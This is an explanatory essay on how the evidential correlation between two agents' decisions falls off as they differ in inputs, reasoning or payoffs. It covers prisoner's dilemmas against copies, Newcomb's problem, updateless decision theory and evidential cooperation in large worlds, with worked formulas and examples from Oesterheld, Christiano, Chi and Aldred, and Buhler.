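# How the correlation between two agents' decisions weakens as the agents become less alike

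## What does it mean for one agent's decision to be evidence about another's?

In decision theory, one agent's decision is evidence about another's when learning the first would change the probability a reasonable person assigns to the second. The agents need not communicate or affect each other. The limiting case is an exact copy, which has the same decision procedure (the process that turns beliefs, goals and observations into a choice) and the same inputs (whatever the agent observes or remembers that the procedure could use). If the procedure involves no chance, the copy will do whatever the original does. The evidence weakens as the agents become less alike. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about how quickly it weakens and whether it should affect what an agent does.

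One event is often evidence about another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, because the first result is evidence about the bias, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The decisions of two people who think alike are related in much the same way, with their shared way of thinking playing the role of the bias.

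Standard models in game theory assume that players choose without influencing each other. Game theorists usually infer that the choices are also probabilistically independent, which would mean that one player's choice is no evidence about another's. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* calls that inference a fallacy. The paper appeals to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events either stand in a causal relation or have a common cause, so players who cannot influence each other may still make correlated choices. The paper uses this argument to answer the charge of "magical thinking", the false belief that your action can influence your opponent's. Economists also use the phrase to describe behaviour. In *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2014) model players who behave as if their expectations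 about an opponent varied with their own choice, and they find that the model fits documented behaviour in several much-studied games. Their finding leaves open whether it is reasonable to play that way.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. Each of two players either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other does. In the one-shot version they play once and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. With a common choice of numbers, your payoffs are these:

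| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

The other player faces the same payoffs as you. Defecting gives you more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, 1 instead of 0 if they defect), so game theorists call it the dominant move. But if you both defect, you each get 1 instead of the 3 you would each get if you both cooperated.

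Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you, and that you care only about your own payoff. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act that causes the best expected results. You cannot affect the copy's choice, so you use the same probability *p* that it cooperates when you evaluate each option. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is always positive. You therefore defect, your copy defects by the same reasoning, and you each get 1.

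Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. You compare acts using the conditional probabilities that the copy cooperates if you do and that it cooperates if you don't. For an exact copy those are 1 and 0, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating can still be better when the copy is imperfect. If you are 90% sure that it will match you whichever way you go, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

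In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a more recent theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An FDT agent facing a psychological twin recognizes that both are following the same reasoning, so if it cooperates, its twin will too. It therefore cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will give the same answer, since both compute the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens it without eliminating it.

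FDT and EDT agree about twins but disagree about some other correlations. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, an agent following EDT should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under FDT she may smoke, because the lesion computes nothing and so doesn't depend on the outcome of her reasoning. Applying FDT therefore requires knowing which correlations come from a shared procedure. This is hard to determine for near-copies, agents that differ from an exact copy in a few features of their make-up or inputs.

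### Measuring the correlation

Anything short of an exact copy calls for a number. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a simple one; Christiano, in *Three reasons to cooperate*, defines the strength of the correlation as

*C* = P(the other cooperates | you cooperate) − P(the other cooperates | you defect).

*C* is 1 for a deterministic exact copy, 0 for a player whose choice has nothing to do with yours, and −1 for one who reliably does the opposite of what you do. Because *C* is a difference, it doesn't measure how cooperative the other player is overall. Someone who cooperates with everybody is an excellent partner, but *C* with that person is 0 because your cooperating gives you no more reason to expect their cooperation than your defecting would. *C* is also not quite the same as the statistical correlation coefficient, though the two are equal when you think you and the other player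 are equally likely to cooperate.

The probabilities in the formula are your credences, or degrees of belief, before you decide, not frequencies in a record of past play. Suppose that two deterministic copies play a thousand times and cooperate every time. A statistician would find no correlation in the record, because nothing in it varies, and couldn't estimate the second term of *C*, because neither copy ever defected. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, makes this point in a footnote and concludes that talk of correlated decisions only makes sense on the Bayesian interpretation, which takes probabilities to be degrees of belief. Before choosing, you might think it 60% likely that you and your copy will both cooperate and 40% likely that you will both defect. Those credences give a *C* of 1, as would credences of 99% and 1%.

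*C* for a given pair of agents therefore depends on what the person estimating it knows. Someone who had already seen the copy's answer would put it at or near 0.

So you also need some credence about your own act, at least on the usual definition of conditional probability, because P(the other cooperates | you defect) is calculated by dividing by the probability that you defect. If you were already certain of cooperating, you would be dividing by zero, and the conditional probability would be undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Isaac Levi's stronger view that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that you have no degrees of belief about what you will do while you are deciding. If Levi is right, *C* has no value at the only time you could use it. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, disagrees and argues that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any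 event, including her own acts. An outside observer could still assign the probabilities, so Levi's objection affects whether the agent can use *C* but not the correlation itself.

### How much correlation is enough

Suppose that cooperating costs you *c* and gives the other player *b*, and that the other player faces the same choice. Write *q*₁ for the probability that the other cooperates if you do, and *q*₂ for the probability that the other cooperates if you defect. By EDT's reckoning, cooperating is worth *q*₁*b* − *c*, and defecting is worth *q*₂*b*. Subtracting the second from the first gives (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*b* − *c*, which is *Cb* − *c*. So EDT recommends cooperating when

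*C* > *c*/*b*.

Cooperating is worthwhile if the other agent is more likely to cooperate when you cooperate than when you don't, and the difference between those two probabilities exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. The condition doesn't depend on how likely the other agent is to cooperate in general.

In Christiano's example, two civilizations glimpse each other once through a wormhole, and each sends one person to play. A player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying as a result, while a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Here *c* is 1% and *b* is 2%, so a player who cares only about surviving should cooperate if *C* is above 0.5. That is a lot to expect of strangers from different worlds, and Christiano thinks the real value of *C* is probably not zero but may well be extremely small.

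Correlation is one of three reasons to cooperate that Christiano distinguishes. The plainest is kindness: you may not want the other person to die. If *K* is how much you value the other's survival compared with your own, kindness alone suffices when *K* is above 0.5. The two reasons add up, so that you should cooperate when *K* + *C* exceeds 0.5. (This is very slightly generous. If your cooperating makes the other likelier to cooperate, it also makes the other likelier to pay the 1% cost, and a kind player minds that. The full condition is *K* + *C* − *KC*/2 > 0.5, and the extra term is negligible when either quantity is small.)

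The remaining reason is reciprocity. The other player may have a policy of cooperating only with people it predicts will cooperate. Your choice is then evidence about its prediction, which determines what it does. Reciprocity could link the decisions of two agents who are nothing alike, if one understands the other well enough. It also raises the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, so it would count towards *C* under the formula above. Christiano counts it separately, uses *C* only for the effect of the players' similarity, and requires kindness, correlation and reciprocity together to exceed 0.5. In a later comment, Christiano regretted calling the second reason "correlation" and thought "similarity" would have been better.

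Reciprocity can be weak even when people are good at predicting each other. A commenter on the post claimed to be pretty good at telling which friends would cooperate. Christiano replied that an opponent's estimate of you depends on much besides your current decision, such as how you have behaved before. Your current decision can't change your past behavior, so a friend who predicts you from that behavior may be right nearly every time and still give you little reason to cooperate on grounds of reciprocity.

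The 0.5 in the wormhole game comes entirely from the payoffs, and other payoffs can lower that threshold almost to zero. The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that you would leave the thousand behind, and otherwise has left the box empty. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that one good way to predict your choice would be to put a replica of you in a replica of your predicament and watch what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as your fellow prisoner. In his version of the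 prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and a prisoner who declines it gives the other a million.

The cost of cooperating is now $1,000 and the benefit to the other is $1,000,000, so *C* need only exceed 0.001. Lewis states the same condition in terms of the replica's reliability, which he measures by averaging the probability that it matches you if you take the thousand and the probability that it matches you if you decline. This average equals (1 + *C*)/2, so it must exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Say you think the replica is 50.1% likely to decline if you decline, and 49.9% likely to decline if you don't. Declining is then worth $501,000 on average, and taking the thousand is worth $499,000 + $1,000 = $500,000.

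Lewis allows that the threshold is slightly higher if a million dollars is less than a thousand times as valuable to you as a thousand dollars. Below the threshold, he notes, you should take the thousand dollars under both EDT and CDT. This can happen because your partner is too unlike you, because you are both apt to choose at random, or because the temptation is too large relative to the prize. The threshold applies to a single partner, and the calculation changes when very many agents face the choice at once.

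### When the other player may or may not be a copy

The rule *C* > *c*/*b* relies on the fact that, in these games, cooperating lowers your payoff by the same amount, *c*, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, so *C* alone doesn't determine what EDT recommends.

In a simple model, suppose you assign probability *s* to the other player running your own procedure on the same inputs, in which case it does what you do. Otherwise it runs something unrelated and cooperates with probability *r* regardless of your choice. The other player's overall probability of cooperating is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* if you cooperate and (1 − *s*)*r* if you defect. *C* is the difference between these, which equals *s*, your probability that you are facing a copy.

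Cooperating earns 3 when the other cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*)*r*. Defecting earns 1 for certain and 4 more when the other cooperates, so it is worth 1 + 4(1 − *s*)*r*. Cooperating is therefore better when

3*s* > 1 + (1 − *s*)*r*,

or, solving for *s*, when *s* > (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*).

| How often unrelated players cooperate (*r*) | Probability of a copy needed (*s*) |
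|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, about 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3/7, about 0.43 |
| 1 | 1/2 |

The more often unrelated players cooperate, the higher the chance of meeting a copy must be for you to do better by cooperating. This is because your choice is no evidence about what unrelated players will do, and you gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Suppose the chance of meeting a copy is *s* = 0.4. If unrelated players never cooperate, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate. If they cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting is worth 2.2, so you should defect.

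The model assumes that the other player runs either your procedure or one with no connection to it, and that your choice doesn't change your estimate of *s*. Real resemblance is often partial, and then *C* can't be calculated from just the probability of facing a copy. The model still gives a rough threshold. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a single opponent, the chance of a full match must be at least about one in three to one in two for EDT to recommend cooperating, far higher than with Lewis's payoffs of a thousand and a million.

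### Should the evidence affect the choice?

A causal decision theorist can accept every probability above and still defect, as Lewis did. He granted that people who decline the thousand are justified in believing that their like-minded partners will probably decline too, but he denied that this is a reason to decline. Your choice doesn't affect whether your partner gives you the million, and either way you are a thousand dollars better off if you take the thousand. Lewis thought this was true however alike the partners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

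The evidentialist replies that CDT has you weigh outcomes you know you will not get. In the exact-copy case, suppose you start out 90% confident that your copy will cooperate. CDT then values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 4.6, even though you know you will get 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Agents who follow the evidence also end up with more money.

Causal theorists have often heard this last point, and they answer that some situations reward irrational choices. CDT can still recommend committing to cooperate in advance. Oesterheld describes a player who learns that someone will copy her overnight and make her play against the copies in the morning. Under CDT, she should commit to cooperating before she goes to sleep, because her commitment will then cause the copies' choices as well as her own. Under CDT, she has no such reason to cooperate once the copies exist, or if the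 other players were not copied from her.

The argument is not settled, and philosophers lean somewhat towards the causal side. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld thinks the case against CDT is much stronger than the case for it. The evidentialist reply seems hard to resist when the other agent is an exact copy, because the outcomes that make defection look attractive cannot occur. It is less persuasive for Lewis's barely reliable replica, where all four outcomes are possible and the argument depends entirely on a 0.1% difference in probability.

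It is also disputed whether EDT recommends taking only one box. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and that her choice and the other party's prediction of it both depend on these. Once she has taken them into account, her choice adds no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Paul Horwich objected that she may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how her mind turns them into a decision, in which case the decision can still be evidence about the prediction.

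## Does a small difference in what two agents see, such as the colour of a hat, matter?

A small difference in what two agents see usually matters very little. Suppose someone copies you, puts a red hat on you and a blue one on your copy, and has you play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. You both know the colours of both hats. Your inputs differ, so you are no longer exact copies and are not guaranteed to choose alike. But few people would decide whether to cooperate based on the colour of a hat, so you would still expect your copy to make the same choice as you.

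A decision procedure can be treated as a function of the problem and the hat. You and your copy apply the same function to the same problem, but you produce *f*(problem, red) and your copy produces *f*(problem, blue). If the hat's colour doesn't affect the output, the two outputs must be equal and *C* is 1, as it would be for an exact copy. The colour of a pocket calculator's case never affects its output, because it never enters the calculation. You can see your hat, so its colour could enter yours. But even if you notice the hat, dislike it and wonder who picked it, *C* is still 1 as long as you would have made the same choice in the other hat.

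### How much correlation the hats remove

You probably don't know your own decision procedure well enough to be certain that it ignores the hat's colour. Let *e* be the probability that it uses the colour in this decision. With probability 1 − *e* it doesn't, and your copy does whatever you do. If it does use the colour, whether your copy makes the same choice depends on how the procedure uses it.

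The two colours might lead to unrelated choices. This is the earlier model of a player who may or may not be a copy, with 1 − *e* as the probability of a copy, so

*C* = 1 − *e*.

Or the two colours might lead to opposite choices. The procedure cooperates in red and defects in blue, or the reverse, and you think the two assignments equally likely. If you cooperate, your copy cooperates only if the procedure ignores the hat, which has probability 1 − *e*. If you defect, your copy cooperates only if the procedure uses the hat, which has probability *e*. So

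*C* = (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*.

| Probability that the procedure uses the hat (*e*) | *C* if the choices are then unrelated | *C* if they are then opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and even odds on each choice, EDT recommends cooperating as long as *e* is below 4/7 (about 0.57) in the unrelated case and below 2/7 (about 0.29) in the opposite case. The colour of a hat is unlikely to have that much influence.

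When each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both formulas follow from *C* = 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the probability that the two choices differ. Unrelated choices differ half the time, so *d* = *e*/2, while opposite choices always differ, so *d* = *e*. The correlation therefore depends on how often the two hats lead to different choices, not on how often the players think about the hats.

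The formulas also assume that your own choice is no evidence of whether the procedure uses the hat, which can be badly wrong. In the opposite case with *e* = 0.1, suppose you are 99% sure that the procedure cooperates if it ignores the hat. You could defect because the procedure ignores the hat and defects anyway (probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009), or because it uses the hat and assigns defection to red (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). So if you defect, the procedure probably used the hat, and the probability that your copy cooperates is 0.05/0.059, or about 85%, compared with about 95% if you cooperate. This lowers *C* from 0.8 to about 0.1. Defecting is now worth about 4.4 and cooperating about 2.8, so EDT recommends defecting.

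That result looks like a licence to exploit your copy. Whether it is one depends on why a hat would ever make you defect.

### Fonts, memories and shoes

The literature contains several examples like the hat. Oesterheld uses a "donation game" with 20 players, adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which each player either adds $2 to everyone else's payoff or adds $5 to their own. If all 20 cooperate they get $38 each, and if all 20 defect they get $5 each. He imagines playing it against near-copies. One has forgotten a particular childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and one reads the instructions in Times New Roman while another reads them in Arial. Oesterheld thinks cooperating is clearly still better. It isn't certain that all 20 will choose alike, but it is very likely, and he expects the correlation to stay strong as differences accumulate, as long as they don't affect anyone's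 reasoning.

A difference in font weakens the case for cooperating even less than a difference in hat colour does, because it splits a large group into parts whose members still decide alike. Suppose the 20 players are exact copies except that ten get their letter in one font and ten in the other. The nine other players with your font will do exactly what you do. Their cooperation is worth $18 to you, which is more than the $5 you would get by defecting. So according to EDT you should cooperate, even if the difference in font makes the other ten players' choices completely unrelated to yours.

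In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) introduce evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to benefit distant agents with other values because your choice is evidence that similar agents do likewise. They imagine that you and a copy of you receive shoes of different colours just before each of you chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They say you can expect with high confidence, though not certainty, that your copy will choose as you do. This example is the first in a list of increasingly different partners, which continues through a copy made a year ago and an identical twin to a randomly chosen alien or AI.

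Chi and Aldred add that the correlation between two agents depends on the decision they face, so *e* has no single value for you and your copy. If somebody asked you both to pick a scarf, the hats would matter a great deal, and your picking the red scarf might be a reason to expect your copy to pick the blue one. Your decisions in the prisoner's dilemma could still be almost perfectly correlated, even though you wore the same two hats. To estimate *e* for a computer program, you could run it with each hat on many similar problems and count how often the answer changed. For a person, you would have to rely on your knowledge of what usually influences people in such decisions.

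### "I have the red hat, so I alone may defect"

If you are wearing a red hat, you might accept that copies should cooperate but be tempted to adopt the rule that everybody cooperates except people in red hats. If your copy followed the same rule, it would cooperate, you would defect, and you would get 5.

Oesterheld considers the same move by a player called Dennis. If a rational player determines what is rational for everyone, Dennis might as well determine that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. Oesterheld calls this clearly absurd, referring to an earlier discussion by Gary Drescher. The other players don't care about Dennis's reasons for exempting himself, but they probably have analogous reasons. If Dennis reasons this way, it is more likely that another player, Dana, is thinking that everyone except Dana should cooperate.

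Your red hat appeals to you as an excuse to defect only because it is yours. Your copy, who wears a blue hat, reasons the same way and uses the blue hat as an excuse, so you both defect and get 1 each.

This changes the earlier calculation, in which your defecting made it 85% likely that your copy would cooperate. That calculation assumed that a procedure that uses the hat gives opposite outputs for the two colours. But a procedure that uses the hat as an excuse to defect will defect whichever colour it sees. If this is the only way the hat could affect the choice, the copies always match, and *C* is 1 even though the procedure uses the hat.

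You could still gain by defecting because of your hat if your copy failed to think of the same excuse. If cooperating would make you 95% confident that your copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2.85. If *q* is the probability that your copy cooperates when you defect because of your hat, defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, which is more than 2.85 only if *q* is above 0.46. You would have to think your copy almost as likely as not to miss the excuse, which is implausible because the excuse is easy to think of and your copy has your mind, your problem and a hat of its own.

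### Matching choices that have different labels

In the examples so far, both players choose between acts with the same names. But suppose you and your copy each sit at a panel with two buttons. The left button cooperates on your panel and defects on your copy's, and you both know this. If you press left, what should you expect your copy to press?

Suppose you cooperate by pressing the left button, but your copy's buttons are swapped, so it cooperates by pressing the right one. If you press left, what your copy does depends on why you pressed it. If you chose by thinking about the payoffs, your copy probably did too, so it presses right and cooperates. If you pressed left out of habit, your copy has the same habit, so it presses left and defects. *C* is close to 1 in the first case and close to −1 in the second, even though the agents and buttons are the same.

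People match acts by their reasons all the time without noticing. In Oesterheld's example, you see Anna hurt her right arm and use her left to bandage it. A few days later, Bob hurts his left arm. You expect him to bandage that arm, rather than his right arm or Anna's, because you know what the bandage was for. Oesterheld generalizes that if you do something only for a certain reason, your act is no evidence of what people who don't know of that reason, or don't care about it, will do.

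Two agents' decisions can be correlated even if their acts don't resemble each other at all. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an essay on whether ECL should change one's charitable priorities, defines two agents as "decision-entangled" in a situation if one agent making decision A is evidence that the other makes decision A′, which may be a different act.

Chi and Aldred work through a case with three agents, who might be copies of one language model whose prompts differ only in the role they assign. One can clap her hands, another can whir her antenna, and the third can stamp her wheel. Each can act to give money to one of the others, or do nothing and keep a smaller sum for herself. No two of them can benefit each other, so they can't trade directly. The table adds the value of *C* each agent needs with her benefactor, from the rule *C* > *c*/*b*.

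| Agent | Keeps by doing nothing | Gives by acting | Could receive | *C* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clapper | $1 | $4 to the whirrer | $7 from the stamper | 1/7, about 0.14 |
| Whirrer | $1 | $5 to the stamper | $4 from the clapper | 1/4, or 0.25 |
| Stamper | $2 | $7 to the clapper | $5 from the whirrer | 2/5, or 0.4 |

Chi and Aldred propose that the clapper should think of her options as giving and keeping rather than clapping and standing still. The others, who reason as she does, will probably redescribe their options in the same way. Her giving is then evidence that the stamper gives. She gets $7 if they both give and $1 if they both keep, so she should clap.

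With nearly identical prompts *C* should be high enough for all three. If it were only 0.3, the stamper would do better to keep her $2. A clapper who could work this out would know that the stamper was going to keep the money regardless, and would have no reason to clap, and the whirrer would then have no reason to whir. The different payoffs would have given the stamper a reason that the other two lacked. (Chance can also separate copies of a language model. In the game described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, two copies with the same prompt have effectively the same probability of cooperating, but each chooses independently. If you thought that this shared probability was either 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds, *C* would be 0.64 before anyone changed a word of the prompt.)

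Redescribing the options has its limits. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that real options don't come with labels such as "benefit others", and that agents in different places may be able to do very different things. They suggest treating the choice as one abstract decision about whether to commit to acting cooperatively. If you commit, you learn that others may cooperate, but not how much they will do.

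In Oesterheld's example of this difficulty, you have one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and you like vanilla twice as much as strawberry. A second player has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. A third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. You all reason alike, know each other's tastes, and must send your parcels before any arrive. Everyone would be better off if you ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second player with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, so it is unclear how much vanilla you should expect back if you send the second player your strawberry cake.

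Knowing that both players use the same procedure doesn't tell you which of the second player's options corresponds to sending one strawberry cake, because none corresponds exactly. Oesterheld treats symmetry as a matter of degree. If one player in a donation game gains slightly more than the rest from cooperation, the right choice may still be obvious to all of them, but in the cake problem the players' positions differ too much for that.

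### When a trivial input has to matter

In some games, copies lose because they ignore a trivial difference between them. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory (UDT), described one. Omega, a perfectly reliable being who appears in many of these puzzles, tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each of you must choose A or B without communicating. You get $10 each if you choose different letters, and otherwise you both get nothing.

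If the copies use a procedure that ignores the number, they both choose the same letter and win nothing. If each tossed a coin instead, they would win the $10 half the time.

Most people can see that one copy should take A and the other B. Wei Dai asked whether an agent could find this answer just by considering what its own choice implies about its copy's. The first version of UDT tried to do this by taking an input, working out what would follow from each possible output, and choosing the output with the best consequences. If your choosing A implies that your copy chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that it chooses B, and you get nothing either way. If instead your choosing either letter implies that your copy chooses the other, both letters look equally good, so you may as well take A. But your copy reasons the same way about its own number and also takes A, so you don't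 get the $10 in this case either.

Wei Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose a whole mapping from inputs to acts. The agent picks the best mapping it could follow without considering its own number, then looks up the act for that number.

| Act for number 1 | Act for number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings are equally good, so the copies also need a common way of breaking ties, such as taking the one listed first. Neither copy has used its number yet, so they are in effect exact copies while they choose the mapping, and they choose the same one. Copy 1 then takes A and copy 2 takes B. If you didn't know in advance which of the two mappings the procedure would pick, your taking A would be conclusive evidence that your copy takes B. *C* is −1 when scored on the letters, because the copies agree perfectly about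 the mapping.

The same remedy helps when the agent ought to ignore its input. In an example from the reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that chooses one act at a time may say "$10" if it starts out expecting its counterpart to say "$10". An agent that compares whole mappings finds that saying "$20" in both cases is best, so it always gets $20.

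The method shows when copies who each want money for themselves would agree to let hat colour affect their decisions. Suppose they choose a mapping from colour to action before they know which hat they will wear. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If the player in one colour defects while the other cooperates, they get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, so they do better to ignore the hats. If defecting against a cooperator paid 7 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, and they would prefer to have the player in one colour defect.

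The player who drew the unlucky colour would then have to cooperate and receive nothing, even though she could get 1 by defecting. She does so only if she chooses updatelessly, acting on the policy she would have chosen before she had her present information. Wei Dai's numbered copies face no such conflict, because they win or lose together. Wei Dai called the remedy straightforward for agents with the same program and preferences, but doubted that reasoning about correlation could always produce a good and fair outcome among agents whose preferences differ.

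### A test for harmless differences

A difference in what two agents see is harmless if it changes neither their reasons nor their payoffs. We can check the payoffs by swapping the hats and seeing whether any number in the table changes. We can check the reasons by replacing any colour, name or number in them with "mine", then seeing whether the two agents still share the same reason and it still leads them to the acts they chose.

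Dennis's reason is that he would like everyone but himself to cooperate, and Dana has the same reason, so the difference in their names passes the test. The numbers in Wei Dai's game don't affect the payoffs, but they fail the test because the reasons depend on them. If "I choose A because my number is 1" is replaced with "I choose A because my number is mine", both copies would choose A. The stamper's extra dollar fails because it changes the payoffs, though this does no harm as long as *C* is above 0.4. A hat can also fail if its colour reveals what the other player has chosen, or if seeing it starts a long train of thought that ends in a different reason for acting.

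## How gradually does the correlation fall as ways of thinking diverge?

Two agents can face the same problem with the same information and still think about it differently. One may be tired, or more cautious, or think for a minute longer. How much this weakens the correlation depends on how the agents reach their decisions. If each weighs many considerations together, and one in a hundred points the other way for the other agent, *C* is still about 0.87. If each works through a hundred steps, with a 1% chance at every step of a difference that reverses the conclusion, *C* is about 0.13.

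You therefore can't infer much about the correlation from the size of a difference alone. Suppose a machine copies you but loses one neuron in every 100,000. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so your copy lacks about 860,000. It may decide exactly as you do, or the loss may have changed how it judges a risk, and you can't tell which from the number of missing neurons.

People who write about near-copies have mostly argued from intuition about how quickly the correlation falls. Some expect it to decline slowly as agents become less alike, while others expect that a change in mood or in the wording of a question is enough to destroy it.

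### The case for a slow decline

Oesterheld expects the correlation to stay strong until the differences between two agents affect their reasoning. He offers no formula for what happens after that, and he suspects that no simple principle describes how the decisions of different agents in different situations are related.

He also doubts the objection that you are correlated only with very close copies of yourself, because very many kinds of mind can follow the same decision theory. Two agents can both follow EDT while wanting different things and estimating probabilities by different methods.

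That answers the objection that only near-copies can share a decision theory, but it doesn't show that sharing one is enough to make two agents' decisions match. Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the other player matches your choice with probability *m* whatever you choose. Cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*m*, so EDT recommends cooperating if *m* is above 5/7, which means *C* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). If one player estimates *C* at 0.5 and the other at 0.4, the first cooperates and the second defects, although both have applied EDT correctly. Their methods of estimating probabilities therefore also have to match.

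A better argument for a slow decline is that good reasoners converge on right answers. Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of the donation game. In one, the organiser tells the players that they think alike, and in the other, that they are all rational. Hofstadter compared the game among rational players to arithmetic, since schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing an answer. Two children may use different methods, and one may be less alert, but both will probably get 39. They agree because each is likely to be right, which doesn't require their minds to be alike.

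We can put a number on this. Suppose that the game has a right answer, that you have no idea beforehand which act it is, and that each player independently gets it wrong with probability *ε*. The players match if both are right or both are wrong, which gives

*C* = (1 − 2*ε*)².

If each player errs 10% of the time, *C* is 0.64, and it stays above 3/7 until the error rate reaches about 17%. Differences in style or temperament affect *C* only if they make a player reason badly.

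But the players must be good at finding the answer, and decision theorists have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, partly because there is normally no organiser to vouch for everyone's rationality.

He also doesn't expect actual decision procedures to be as similar as those in the thought experiments, and if he received Hofstadter's letter, he wouldn't think of his answer as settling the others' with near certainty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an introduction to ECL under its older name, is more cautious still, allowing that it may be "extremely rare" for two people to reason similarly enough that they should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if both know how similar they are. So you can believe in a slow decline and still think that *C* between two ordinary acquaintances is close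 to 0. The dispute is mostly about pairs that are much more alike, such as you today and you tomorrow.

### Buhler's case for fragility

Jim Buhler, who studied the question on a research fellowship in 2022, thinks that even such close pairs may not be correlated. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023, Buhler argues that people who discuss correlated decisions underestimate how much has to go right. Two agents must meet three conditions:

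- They have compatible decision theories. Roughly, either both theories count correlation as a reason to cooperate or neither does.
- They form beliefs in ways that agree. Given similar evidence, they reach similar conclusions about whether their decisions are correlated.
- They have compatible evidence about whether their decisions are correlated.

Buhler uses two players, John and Arif, to show that agents can share a decision theory without making the same decision. Both follow EDT, but Arif thinks that a shared theory isn't enough to correlate their decisions, and that the other conditions aren't met in this case. Under EDT, he should therefore defect, whatever John believes.

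Buhler thinks humans will seldom meet the condition about forming beliefs. If you tell Alice something that ought to change her mind, how far she changes it may depend on her mood, how well she knows you, and your status, looks and voice. Two versions of Alice who hear the same fact on different days from different people may therefore form different beliefs and make unrelated decisions. For the same reason, Buhler doubts that his own decisions are correlated even with those of a slightly earlier or later self, or of a near-perfect copy in slightly different surroundings.

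Buhler calls this a butterfly effect, after the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat can alter the weather weeks later. The comparison gives his argument limited support. A small disturbance can make it impossible to predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given January day, but Oslo will still be colder in January than in July. Similarly, a bad mood may change the order of Alice's thoughts, which arguments she finds vivid and how long she takes, without changing her answer. The disturbance breaks the correlation only if it changes her answer, and Buhler doesn't estimate how often that happens. He has also said that he stated his views more strongly in the essay than he held them.

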